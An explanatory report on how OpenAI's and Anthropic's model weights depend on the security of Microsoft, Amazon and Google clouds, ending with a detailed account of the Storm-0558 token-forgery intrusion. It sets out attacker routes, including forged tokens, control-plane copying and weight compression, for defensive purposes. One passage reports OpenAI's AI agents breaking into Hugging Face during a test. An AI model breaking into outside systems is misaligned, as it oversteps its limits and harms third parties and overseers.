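# How OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the security of Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud

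## What an AI lab rents, and who must protect which part

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, train and run their AI models largely on computers rented from cloud providers, which also rent out storage and software services. Their main providers are Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google (Google Cloud).

A lab that rents computers from a cloud provider also relies on the provider's security. The provider guards the data centre, maintains the software that keeps customers' work separate, and runs the system that checks logins. This security is called inherited protection. The customer depends on it, but the provider designs and operates it and can fail to do either well.

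A lab can benefit from inheriting its cloud provider's security. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, argues that organisations with their own data centres often lack the resources to meet all their security duties. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that AI research was already benefiting from some established software-security standards because cloud providers hosted the models. However, a lab cannot repair a flaw in a part it does not run, and may never see it.

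### Why weights are worth stealing

A lab's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights through a cloud provider, but there is a clear incentive to try, because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, gives prices that are now old but show the size of the gap. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, so GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 11 trillion words of output.

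A thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. The lab could not supervise how the thief used the model, because it can refuse dangerous requests and close abusive accounts only on servers it controls. It also could not recall the copy. RAND cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

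A lab can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while they travel over a network. To answer a question, however, an AI chip repeatedly multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the user's text, and an ordinary chip can do this only when both are readable. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, a guide from a leading maker of these chips, confirms that software must eventually decrypt a model in memory to process it. So the weights of a model that serves customers day and night are always readable in memory on every machine that runs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, therefore calls for tamper protection around the chip's memory as well as its computing cores. Confidential computing aims to reduce this exposure with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated in use, even from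 the machine's operator.

### The layers of a rented cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of machines joined by a fast network. Its bottom layer is the building, with its guards, locks, power and cooling. An intruder there can steal a disk or plug in a malicious device; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The next layer is the hardware (servers, AI chips, network equipment) and its firmware, the built-in software that starts a component and controls how it works. All the layers above rely on the firmware, so malicious firmware is hard to detect from them.

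The next part is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual machines and keeps them apart. It lets a provider serve many customers on the same equipment. Each customer's separate share of the cloud is called a tenant. The hypervisor allocates the memory, and whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read that memory. *Security Model*, by the AI company Cohere, states that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

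The control plane is the provider's set of management systems. It carries out every tenant's commands, such as when a lab's engineer orders a thousand machines, attaches a disk or gives a colleague access to a storage area. An attacker who can issue commands there may only need to copy a virtual machine's disk, or give a new account access to it, rather than break into the machine itself.

The control plane relies on an identity system to confirm that a command comes from the lab. An engineer or a program proves who they are, for example with a password and a hardware key, and receives an access token, a signed digital pass that contains their identity and often their permissions. The identity system computes the signature with a secret called a signing key. The service that receives the token checks the signature and, if it is valid, accepts the contents, normally without asking for the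 password again. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore create a token in somebody else's name that passes this check.

Storage holds the files that no machine is currently using, including saved copies of the weights. The lab's own software runs on top of all this and consists of the operating system inside each virtual machine, the training programs, and the service that passes users' questions to the model and returns its answers.

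NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how responsibilities are divided on systems with confidential computing. The platform operator manages the physical host, firmware updates, networking, storage and monitoring, but should have no access to unencrypted weights or the keys that decrypt them. On machines without confidential computing, no technical barrier prevents that access, so the lab has to rely on the operator's internal rules.

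### What each provider undertakes to protect

Every large cloud provider publishes a statement of shared responsibility, which lists the security tasks it performs and those it leaves to the customer. These statements are only a public baseline, because they are written for all customers and a buyer the size of OpenAI or Anthropic may well have negotiated different terms.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon manages everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the building. The customer's share depends on the service. A customer who rents virtual machines through EC2 must patch the operating system inside them and configure the firewall. With the storage service S3, Amazon also runs the operating system and platform, and the customer manages only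 the data, encryption options and permissions. Amazon therefore handles more of the security when a lab stores its model weights in S3 than when it loads them onto a rented machine.

AWS also divides responsibility for individual security controls. Customers "fully inherit" physical and environmental controls from AWS. Patching, configuration and staff training are shared, meaning that each side does its own. Amazon and the lab each train their own employees, for example.

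How Microsoft divides security responsibilities with a customer depends on the type of service. Microsoft takes on more when the customer rents a platform on which to run its own programs than when it rents bare infrastructure, and more still when it rents finished software. The customer is always responsible for its data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management. *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, an older Microsoft paper from 2015, gives Microsoft part of the responsibility for identity too. The customer decides whether to require a second proof of identity at login, and Microsoft has to ensure that the feature works. A lab that chooses all the right settings therefore still depends on Microsoft to make them work.

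Under a note on AI services in Microsoft's current guidance, Microsoft secures the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's safeguards, while the customer is responsible for its own data and for how it uses the AI. The note applies to businesses that use a model, and does not cover a lab whose model Microsoft hosts for others.

Google Cloud divides the work in much the same way. Google is always responsible for securing the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer is always responsible for its own data and access policies. A customer who rents bare infrastructure takes on most of the security duties. Google considers this model inadequate because most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, a claim it attributes to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It prefers a model it calls "shared fate", in which it also provides secure default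 settings, ready-made configurations that customers can copy, and help with insurance. This gives customers better tools for securing their own part of the system but no control over Google's part.

### A weights file in cloud storage

Suppose a lab finishes training a model and saves the weights as a two-terabyte file in a provider's storage service. When a server needs the model, it gets a token from the identity system and presents it to the storage service. The service checks the token's signature and the permissions, decrypts the file and sends it over an encrypted connection. The server then loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips.

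The providers' statements largely make clear who configures each layer. The table's answers on reading and noticing are inferences from how such systems usually work on machines without confidential computing.

| Layer | Who configures it | Who can read the weights | Who would notice a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | A thief with a stolen disk gets only encrypted data; someone at a running machine may get further | Provider |
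| Hardware and firmware | Provider, with software from the chip makers | Whoever controls the firmware, once the weights are in memory | Provider, if anyone |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Whoever controls the host machine, once the weights are in memory | Provider |
| Control plane | Provider builds it; lab issues commands | Anyone who can issue commands as the lab, by copying disks or changing permissions | Lab, from its activity logs; provider, for actions those logs omit |
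| Identity system | Provider runs it and holds the signing keys; lab sets up accounts and login rules | Anyone with a token that the storage service accepts | Lab may spot an odd login; provider is better placed to recognise a forged token |
| Storage | Provider runs it; lab sets permissions and encryption | Accounts the lab has admitted, and the provider's own decrypting software | Lab, from its access logs |
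| Lab's own software | Lab | The lab's engineers and programs with access | Lab |

Encryption in storage protects a file from someone who steals the disk, but the storage service ordinarily decrypts the file for any caller with the right permissions. An attacker can therefore read the file by stealing a valid token that carries those permissions.

The size of the file helps the defender because terabytes leaving a network should stand out, but RAND warns against relying on this too heavily. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief who can run programs where the weights are stored could shrink a two-terabyte file with 16 bits per weight to half a terabyte. RAND adds that for models made up of many partly separate "experts", even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities.

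AWS does not include detecting a theft among its examples of shared controls. Google Cloud acknowledges that the two sides' duties in incident management "aren't easily defined", and that many investigations need the provider's close cooperation. In the example, the lab could see from its logs that one of its own accounts had read the file at an unusual hour, but it would probably need the provider's help to find out that the account's token was forged.

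The company responsible for a security task is not always the one that suffers when that task fails. Suppose the lab requires a second proof of identity from everyone, but the provider's identity system accepts a forged token and an attacker copies the model's weights. The lab bears the loss even though the provider failed. A contract might entitle the lab to compensation, and Google Cloud offers customers a route to cyber-insurance through Munich Re and Allianz for "the risks that you must accept", but neither would undo the theft. A stolen model could also harm people outside both companies if it helped someone carry out a serious attack, which is why RAND treats the theft of future models as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial one.

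### RAND's five security levels

The protection a lab needs depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, and asked which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It used the answers to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop.

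A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort. SL3 adds protection against criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 extends this to most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the most capable countries can each mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which such a state gives top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation of this kind as having a thousand specialists, knowledge years ahead of what is public, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

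Ordinary cloud service can meet only some of the requirements on this scale. RAND accepts a standard provider's data centre as sufficient physical security for SL2. For SL3, it calls for weights to be kept on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. It gives AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, as an example that qualifies and standard AWS as one that does not. Other organisations should not use the machines that hold the weights. Any supplier whose staff or services could reach the weights must also be about as secure as the lab, so under this scheme a lab cannot rise above SL2 if its cloud provider is only at SL2. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the lab's hardware. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet its storage rules at that level, though a made-to-order one might. It considered SL5 out of reach for everyone in 2024.

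RAND designed these security levels as benchmarks for discussion, not for certification. Its experts agreed much less about the upper levels than about SL1 and SL2. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed completely. A lab in the cloud may have fewer independent layers than it thinks. In the example above, the storage permissions, the decryption and the control plane may all accept tokens from the same identity system, in which case a single forged token could open all three.

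## Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run

A token forged at one cloud provider gives access only to what a lab keeps with that provider. The damage a breach could do therefore depends on which companies hold which models, and on who operates the machines. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft for years and now uses several large clouds. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both labs also rent from specialist AI clouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Both also plan data centres of their own.

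### OpenAI's move from one cloud to several

OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft began with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). While the partnership lasted, an attacker looking for OpenAI's models in the cloud had one main provider to break into.

In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up that right too. OpenAI was restructuring as a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft would hold about 27%. OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

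Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. The API had to stay on Azure until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. OpenAI could already put its other products on any cloud, and could offer the API on any cloud to US national security customers.

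OpenAI soon used its new freedom to sign a seven-year, $38 billion contract for computing from AWS, announced in November 2025. Amazon became an investor in OpenAI in 2026. By that spring, OpenAI had deals with both AWS and Google Cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced revised terms that let it serve all its products on any cloud, ending the API exclusivity that was meant to last until AGI. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

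The next day, OpenAI (2026) put its models, including GPT-5.5, into a limited preview on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many companies. Amazon (2026) added newer OpenAI models through the summer. In August it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, to eligible customers, but anyone who stole the model could use it without passing the eligibility check. On 8 September Amazon made GPT-6 Astra, which it called OpenAI's most capable model to date, generally available on Bedrock.

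### What Microsoft's licence covers

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft also holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The licence includes models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, end when the expert panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

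In October 2025, Microsoft had rights through 2032 to the weights of OpenAI's released models. It had a more limited claim on models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, which Microsoft counts as research. For other models, the research category excludes the architecture, the weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

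The April 2026 revision made the licence to models and products non-exclusive and kept its end date. OpenAI did not mention the research rights in its announcement, so it is unclear whether they continue unchanged.

Microsoft must have working copies of some OpenAI models, because it runs them in its own Azure service. Its right to use the weights does not show that it has received every model the right covers. The two announcements do not state where Microsoft keeps its copies or which employees may open them. The approvals that OpenAI requires from its own staff would not necessarily apply to those copies.

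The October agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology for this before AGI is declared, it must stay within limits on computing power, but these are well above the size of the systems that train today's leading models. Some of Microsoft's AI developers may therefore have a legitimate reason to work with OpenAI's models, which would give attackers more accounts to try to steal. This is an inference from the agreement, since neither company has described how Microsoft limits access internally.

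### Anthropic's three large clouds

*Cloud Next Live, Claude Code Pro Pricing Reversal & Multi-Cloud Patterns* (2026), a daily industry briefing, describes AWS as Anthropic's primary infrastructure for both training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). It reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed $100 billion to AWS. The briefing is a secondary source, and such commitments are better evidence of a partnership's intended scale than of what is running today.

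Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google covers up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to the same briefing. Anthropic added Azure as a provider in November 2025, when it announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Anthropic's choice of chips affects how much it has to trust each provider. When a lab rents NVIDIA chips, the chip and its firmware come from NVIDIA, while the cloud provider runs the rest. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and a lab that uses them on AWS relies on Amazon for the chip, its low-level software, the control plane and the building. A lab that uses TPUs on Google Cloud relies on Google in the same way. Relying on one company for all of these reduces the number of suppliers that could make a mistake, but it also leaves fewer outsiders able to catch one. Each kind of chip also needs its own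 version of the software that runs the model, so using several kinds gives Anthropic more code to secure.

### Who operates the machines

A lab can run its own software on rented machines, give the cloud provider a copy of the model to run, or run the model itself while the provider sells access to it. Who can access the model's weights depends on the arrangement, which the size of the contract does not show.

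Labs train their models on rented machines and run many of their own products there. The provider normally runs the layers up to the hypervisor, but OpenAI seems to be more involved in the lower layers than an ordinary tenant. OpenAI wrote in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* that it had "co-developed, brought up, and maintained" its first three generations of supercomputers with its partners. An OpenAI job advertisement for a senior security engineer includes "bare-metal hardware and firmware" among the things the team protects. OpenAI may therefore do some of the checking that the providers publicly assign to themselves, but the terms that would settle this are not public.

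Microsoft runs its own copies of OpenAI's models on Azure. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft runs the inference and that customers' data stays within Azure. Amazon does the same for OpenAI's models and for Claude in Bedrock.

According to AWS's *Data protection* guide, AWS has a separate "Model Deployment Account" in each region (a group of data centres in one area) for every company that supplies models to Bedrock. After a company delivers a model, Bedrock copies the company's inference and training software into that account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account, and the company cannot access it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock.

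AWS presents this separation as a protection for customers, because the developer cannot see their prompts, the answers or Bedrock's logs. The separation also prevents the developer from monitoring its own weights. The AWS guide mentions software but not weights, though Bedrock could not run a model without them. If someone copied the weights from a deployment account, the developer would probably have to learn of it from AWS. If AWS ran a model in ten regions, it would have ten such accounts to protect.

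Amazon also claims that Bedrock runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models with "zero operator access at the chip", enforced by hardware. If this is true, it would protect the weights from some Amazon staff while the model is running. It does not by itself protect them earlier, when OpenAI delivers the model and AWS stores it.

Google runs Claude on its Agent Platform in a service called "Google managed". Google Cloud advertises that Claude there "inherits Google Cloud's full security posture", so Claude is also exposed to Google Cloud's security weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google also sets its own retirement date for each model, which can differ from Anthropic's. A model could therefore stay on Google's machines after Anthropic has withdrawn it from its own API, and its weights there would still need protection.

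Anthropic also operates services that the providers sell, such as Claude Platform on AWS, which launched on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). AWS handles logins and billing, and Anthropic runs the models. At the launch, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* said that customers' data would leave the AWS boundary. Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, says that inference now runs on AWS infrastructure, though Anthropic may still use machines elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Customers could easily assume from the product's name that Claude had always run on Amazon's machines.

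This service still uses the AWS identity system. When a customer sends a request, AWS creates a signed token identifying the customer and forwards it to Anthropic. An attacker who could forge such a token might be able to pose as the customer and read its stored prompts and files. The forged token alone would not give the attacker access to the weights, because customers have no permission to read them.

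Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for accessing AI models, offers Claude in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists one that runs on Azure and another that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates both, and Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator of the Azure version. Google Cloud sells an "Anthropic managed" service alongside the one it manages itself. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that inference for the Anthropic-managed service runs on Google Cloud.

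| Service | Who runs the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research clusters, as OpenAI described them in 2024 | OpenAI | Azure |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Azure |
| OpenAI's models and Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform (Google managed) | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
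| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS; possibly elsewhere for older workspaces |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure version | Anthropic | Azure |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic version | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, which may itself be rented |

Many business customers prefer the cloud provider to run the model. InfoQ quoted an engineer who finds OpenAI's models on Azure "much easier to get approved" in German companies than Claude in Foundry, because Anthropic operates Claude there. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government security approvals, or that want only AWS to process their data. These customers are concerned about their own prompts and documents. To address that concern, the lab has to hand its model weights to the cloud provider and give up most of its ability to monitor them.

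The cloud providers do not all have the same Anthropic models. Of the Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. Foundry customers can use the more capable Fable models, and the Mythos models that Anthropic restricts to selected customers, only from Anthropic's infrastructure. Amazon, by contrast, offers Fable 5.1 to all Bedrock customers, and Google's own service includes both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A thief who broke into the Azure version of Claude would therefore not get Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic does not explain the difference in its documentation, and the reason could be a shortage of suitable chips or a security decision.

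### OpenAI's account of its research clusters

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protects the models it is still developing, and calls unreleased model weights "paramount to protect". At the time, OpenAI built its research systems on Azure and managed them with Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across many machines.

OpenAI relied on Microsoft's Entra ID for its identity system. It used Entra ID to detect unusual logins and to ask for extra proof of identity when a login looked risky, and combined it with its own detection tools.

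A researcher who wanted to open storage that held model weights had to request access through AccessManager, an OpenAI service in which GPT-4 could suggest a narrow role that fitted the task. More than one person had to approve the request, and the permission expired after a set time. A private link connected the storage to OpenAI's environment to reduce its exposure to the internet. When the researcher opened the files, Azure checked her identity and her permission.

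An attacker who reached the weights would still have had to get them out of OpenAI's network, whose rules blocked traffic to any internet address not on an approved list. Kubernetes policies restricted what each program could do, and OpenAI ran some riskier tasks in gVisor, which adds another barrier between a program and the machine. OpenAI also required several people to approve changes to the code that configured its infrastructure, hired a security consultancy to try to break in, and kept the details of its detection systems secret.

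These controls protect well against a dishonest employee or an outsider who has stolen one employee's password, but less well against a failure of Microsoft's identity system. AccessManager belongs to OpenAI, but Azure enforces its decisions. If an attacker could forge an Entra ID token for a researcher who already had permission to read the weights, Azure might accept it without anyone at OpenAI approving a new request. The attacker would still have to reach the private storage and get the data past the network rules. Whether those barriers would hold depends partly on how the engineers who administer them log in. If they also use Entra ID, an attacker could forge an administrator's token and change the rules. OpenAI does not specify in its description whether they do.

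The 2024 account is limited evidence about OpenAI today. OpenAI called it a snapshot and introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include". The account also covers only the research environment, so the approvals and network rules it describes would not protect the copies of the weights that Microsoft and Amazon run in their own services.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was raising the security standards of the environments where it trains and tests models, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. The immediate cause was a July test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some work in its research clusters, including runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. These measures limit what a model can reach from inside a cluster. Some, such as tighter network rules, could also make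 it harder for a human intruder to steal model weights.

The August post is an update on safeguards, and it is unclear how much of the 2024 design still applies. OpenAI clearly no longer relies on Azure alone, since it now has a contract with AWS and its job advertisement refers to "multi-cloud infrastructure". The 2024 account is good evidence that OpenAI once depended on Entra ID to protect its unreleased weights, but weaker evidence that OpenAI still does. It does not establish which identity system protects OpenAI's clusters outside Azure.

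### What each extra host adds to the risk

Using several clouds protects a lab against outages and strengthens its negotiating position, but it does not make the model weights harder to steal, because a thief needs only one copy.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Imagine that three providers hold the same weights. The chance of a theft in a given year is 2% at two of them and 5% at the third. (These figures are invented.) The weights stay safe only if all three providers keep them safe, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 91.2%. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder, about 8.8%. For any number of providers the formula is

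P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the yearly risk at provider i and Π means that the terms for all the providers are multiplied together.

The risk would be about 4% with only the two safer providers, and adding the third more than doubles it. If the third were as safe as the others, the total would be only 5.9%, so the security of the weakest host matters more than the number of hosts.

The formula assumes that a theft at one provider doesn't change the chance of a theft at another, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Providers use some of the same chips and software, so one flaw could expose several of them. An attacker who took over the account of a lab employee with access to every cloud could also steal from all of them.

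If thefts tend to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, the two safer providers would lose the weights only in years when the weakest one did too, and the chance would be 5%. If two thefts never happened in the same year, it would be 9%. With these invented figures, the chance is between 5% and 9% however the risks are related. The assumption of independence matters less than the estimates for the individual providers, which outsiders have little basis for making.

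Adding a provider could also change the risk at the others. A lab's security team has to learn each cloud's permissions and logs, and may make more mistakes in each if it looks after three. But a lab that can move its work elsewhere can push harder for a provider to fix a weakness.

The calculation must also be done separately for each model. A theft from the Azure version of Claude in Foundry could expose Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, so that service adds nothing to the risk for Mythos. Amazon hosts GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft almost certainly does too, because OpenAI's products normally go to Azure first. Even if OpenAI moved its own work to AWS, Microsoft would remain part of the calculation, because its licence lets it keep using OpenAI's models through 2032.

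## The provider's identity system: the Storm-0558 intrusion

Providers publish little about how their defences fail, so outsiders can seldom estimate how likely a theft is at any one of them. A 2023 intrusion at Microsoft is better documented. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, forged access tokens with it and read the email of US officials who dealt with China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

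### How a cloud service decides to trust a token

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that a signing key is private and that the identity system publishes a matching public key, which services use to check signatures. Having the public key does not let anyone make signatures.

Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by a cloud security company, reproduces part of the public key that matched the stolen one. It belongs to RSA, a widely used signature scheme. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. In simplified form, the signer condenses the token into a number h and computes the signature

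s = h^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The service computes s^e mod n and accepts the signature if the result is h. Take the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and a token that condenses to 4. The signer computes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The service computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, and the signature passes. In a real key n has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out d from n and e.

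A valid signature proves only that the signer had the private key. The service still has to establish that the token is the right one for the purpose. A careful service goes through these steps:

1. It reads which key signed the token and finds that key on the identity system's published list.
2. It checks the signature.
3. It checks the issuer, the identity system named in the token, and confirms that this key may sign for that issuer.
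4. It checks that the token is meant for this service and has not expired.
5. It works out what the user named in the token may do.

The service can normally do all this without checking with the identity system that it issued the token. This saves time but also helps a forger. Wiz points out that an attacker with the key can create tokens offline, so the customer's Azure records don't show their creation.

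### An old key and a missing check

Microsoft has one identity system for consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com, and another, Entra ID, for the accounts of companies and governments. OpenAI relied on Entra ID in 2024 to protect its research clusters. The two systems have separate signing keys, and a consumer key should not work for a company's account.

Storm-0558 used a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one remains useful, and Microsoft had automated this for Entra ID. Staff still replaced keys by hand, and infrequently, in the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but difficulties strengthening the consumer system delayed this. The same year, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft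 stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys.

Wiz traced the key through old copies of Microsoft's published lists in the Internet Archive. The key's certificate had expired on 4 April 2021. Microsoft describes the key as inactive, because its own systems no longer signed tokens with it, but in 2023 they still accepted tokens that someone else had signed with it.

The key should still have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also gave access to enterprise mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing consumer and enterprise keys at a common address for applications that accept both kinds of account. These applications must check that a token for an enterprise account was not signed with a consumer key. Microsoft's documentation explained this, but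 the software library it gave developers for validating tokens checked only the signature. Microsoft's own mail developers began using the common address in 2022, assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks, and did not add the missing one.

The mistake was in Microsoft's code, so customers could not have fixed it by changing their settings. Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered it. The company told the Board that the group might have found it by trial and error, and that the group had used test tenants to work out how to get round Microsoft's security measures. Anyone can rent a tenant, so an attacker interested in a lab's storage could also practise on their own account, where the lab would not see the attempts.

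### From a forged token to 60,000 emails

Storm-0558 forged tokens in its victims' names and presented them to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service. It then requested a token for Exchange Online, the system that holds organisations' mail. A separate design flaw let the group keep its access by exchanging an old Exchange Online token for a new one. Its scripts downloaded messages and attachments. The victims' passwords and login rules did not protect them, because users normally pass those checks to get a token and the group had forged its own.

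Microsoft reported activity from as early as 15 May 2023. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun sooner, because Microsoft had based that date on logs it ordinarily kept for 30 days. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and had access to some for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, and R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China.

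The group could have taken far more, because the key and the missing check together gave it access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft believes that the group limited itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The Board names no AI lab among the victims, but it leaves most of the organisations unnamed.

### How the State Department noticed

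The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and on 16 June a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule checked MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes, for programs that did not normally open them. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

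Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence. The State Department had paid for one, but few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging, but it had not collected that data for the preceding weeks, so Commerce could not examine the intrusion for itself. Microsoft at first dated the group's theft of data from Commerce to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June.

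The US cyber security agency CISA re-created the attack, apart from the forgery, and found that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any victim with the log could in principle have detected the intrusion, but the log is enormous, and the State Department's detection rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford both the licence for the log and the analysts, but a customer can analyse only what its provider records and shares.

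The forged tokens also misled investigators. Microsoft at first assumed that malware on the victims' devices had stolen genuine tokens. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which produced nothing useful. Microsoft discovered the forgery after it compared the group's activity with its records of issued tokens and found no match. Customers could not have made that comparison because they did not have Microsoft's records.

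The Board dates this discovery to about 26 June and the invalidation of the key to 24 June, which would mean that Microsoft cancelled the key about two days before it understood how the group was using it. The Board cites Microsoft's July 2023 analysis for the 24 June date, but that analysis gives a different sequence. Microsoft's web mail stopped accepting tokens signed with the key on 27 June, Microsoft finished replacing the key on 29 June, and it blocked the remaining tokens for consumer accounts on 3 July. The archived lists that Wiz examined fit these later dates, because the public key disappeared from them between 27 June and 5 July. If Microsoft's dates are right, the key could still be used to access enterprise mail for eleven days after the State Department raised the alarm.

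### How the key got out

Nobody outside Storm-0558 is known to have an answer to this. Microsoft's main lead is an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 it completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, and the group captured an access token and replayed it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's corporate network. The group had access to that network between April and August 2021 and searched it for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure.

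Microsoft suspects that the two intrusions are connected because it knows of no other intrusions by the same group, but it told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had no direct evidence of a link.

In June 2023 Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it and that the group had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. Microsoft assigned teams to establish how each kind of theft could have happened, and to prove that it could not happen again the same way and that Microsoft would now detect it. The work was still going on nine months later.

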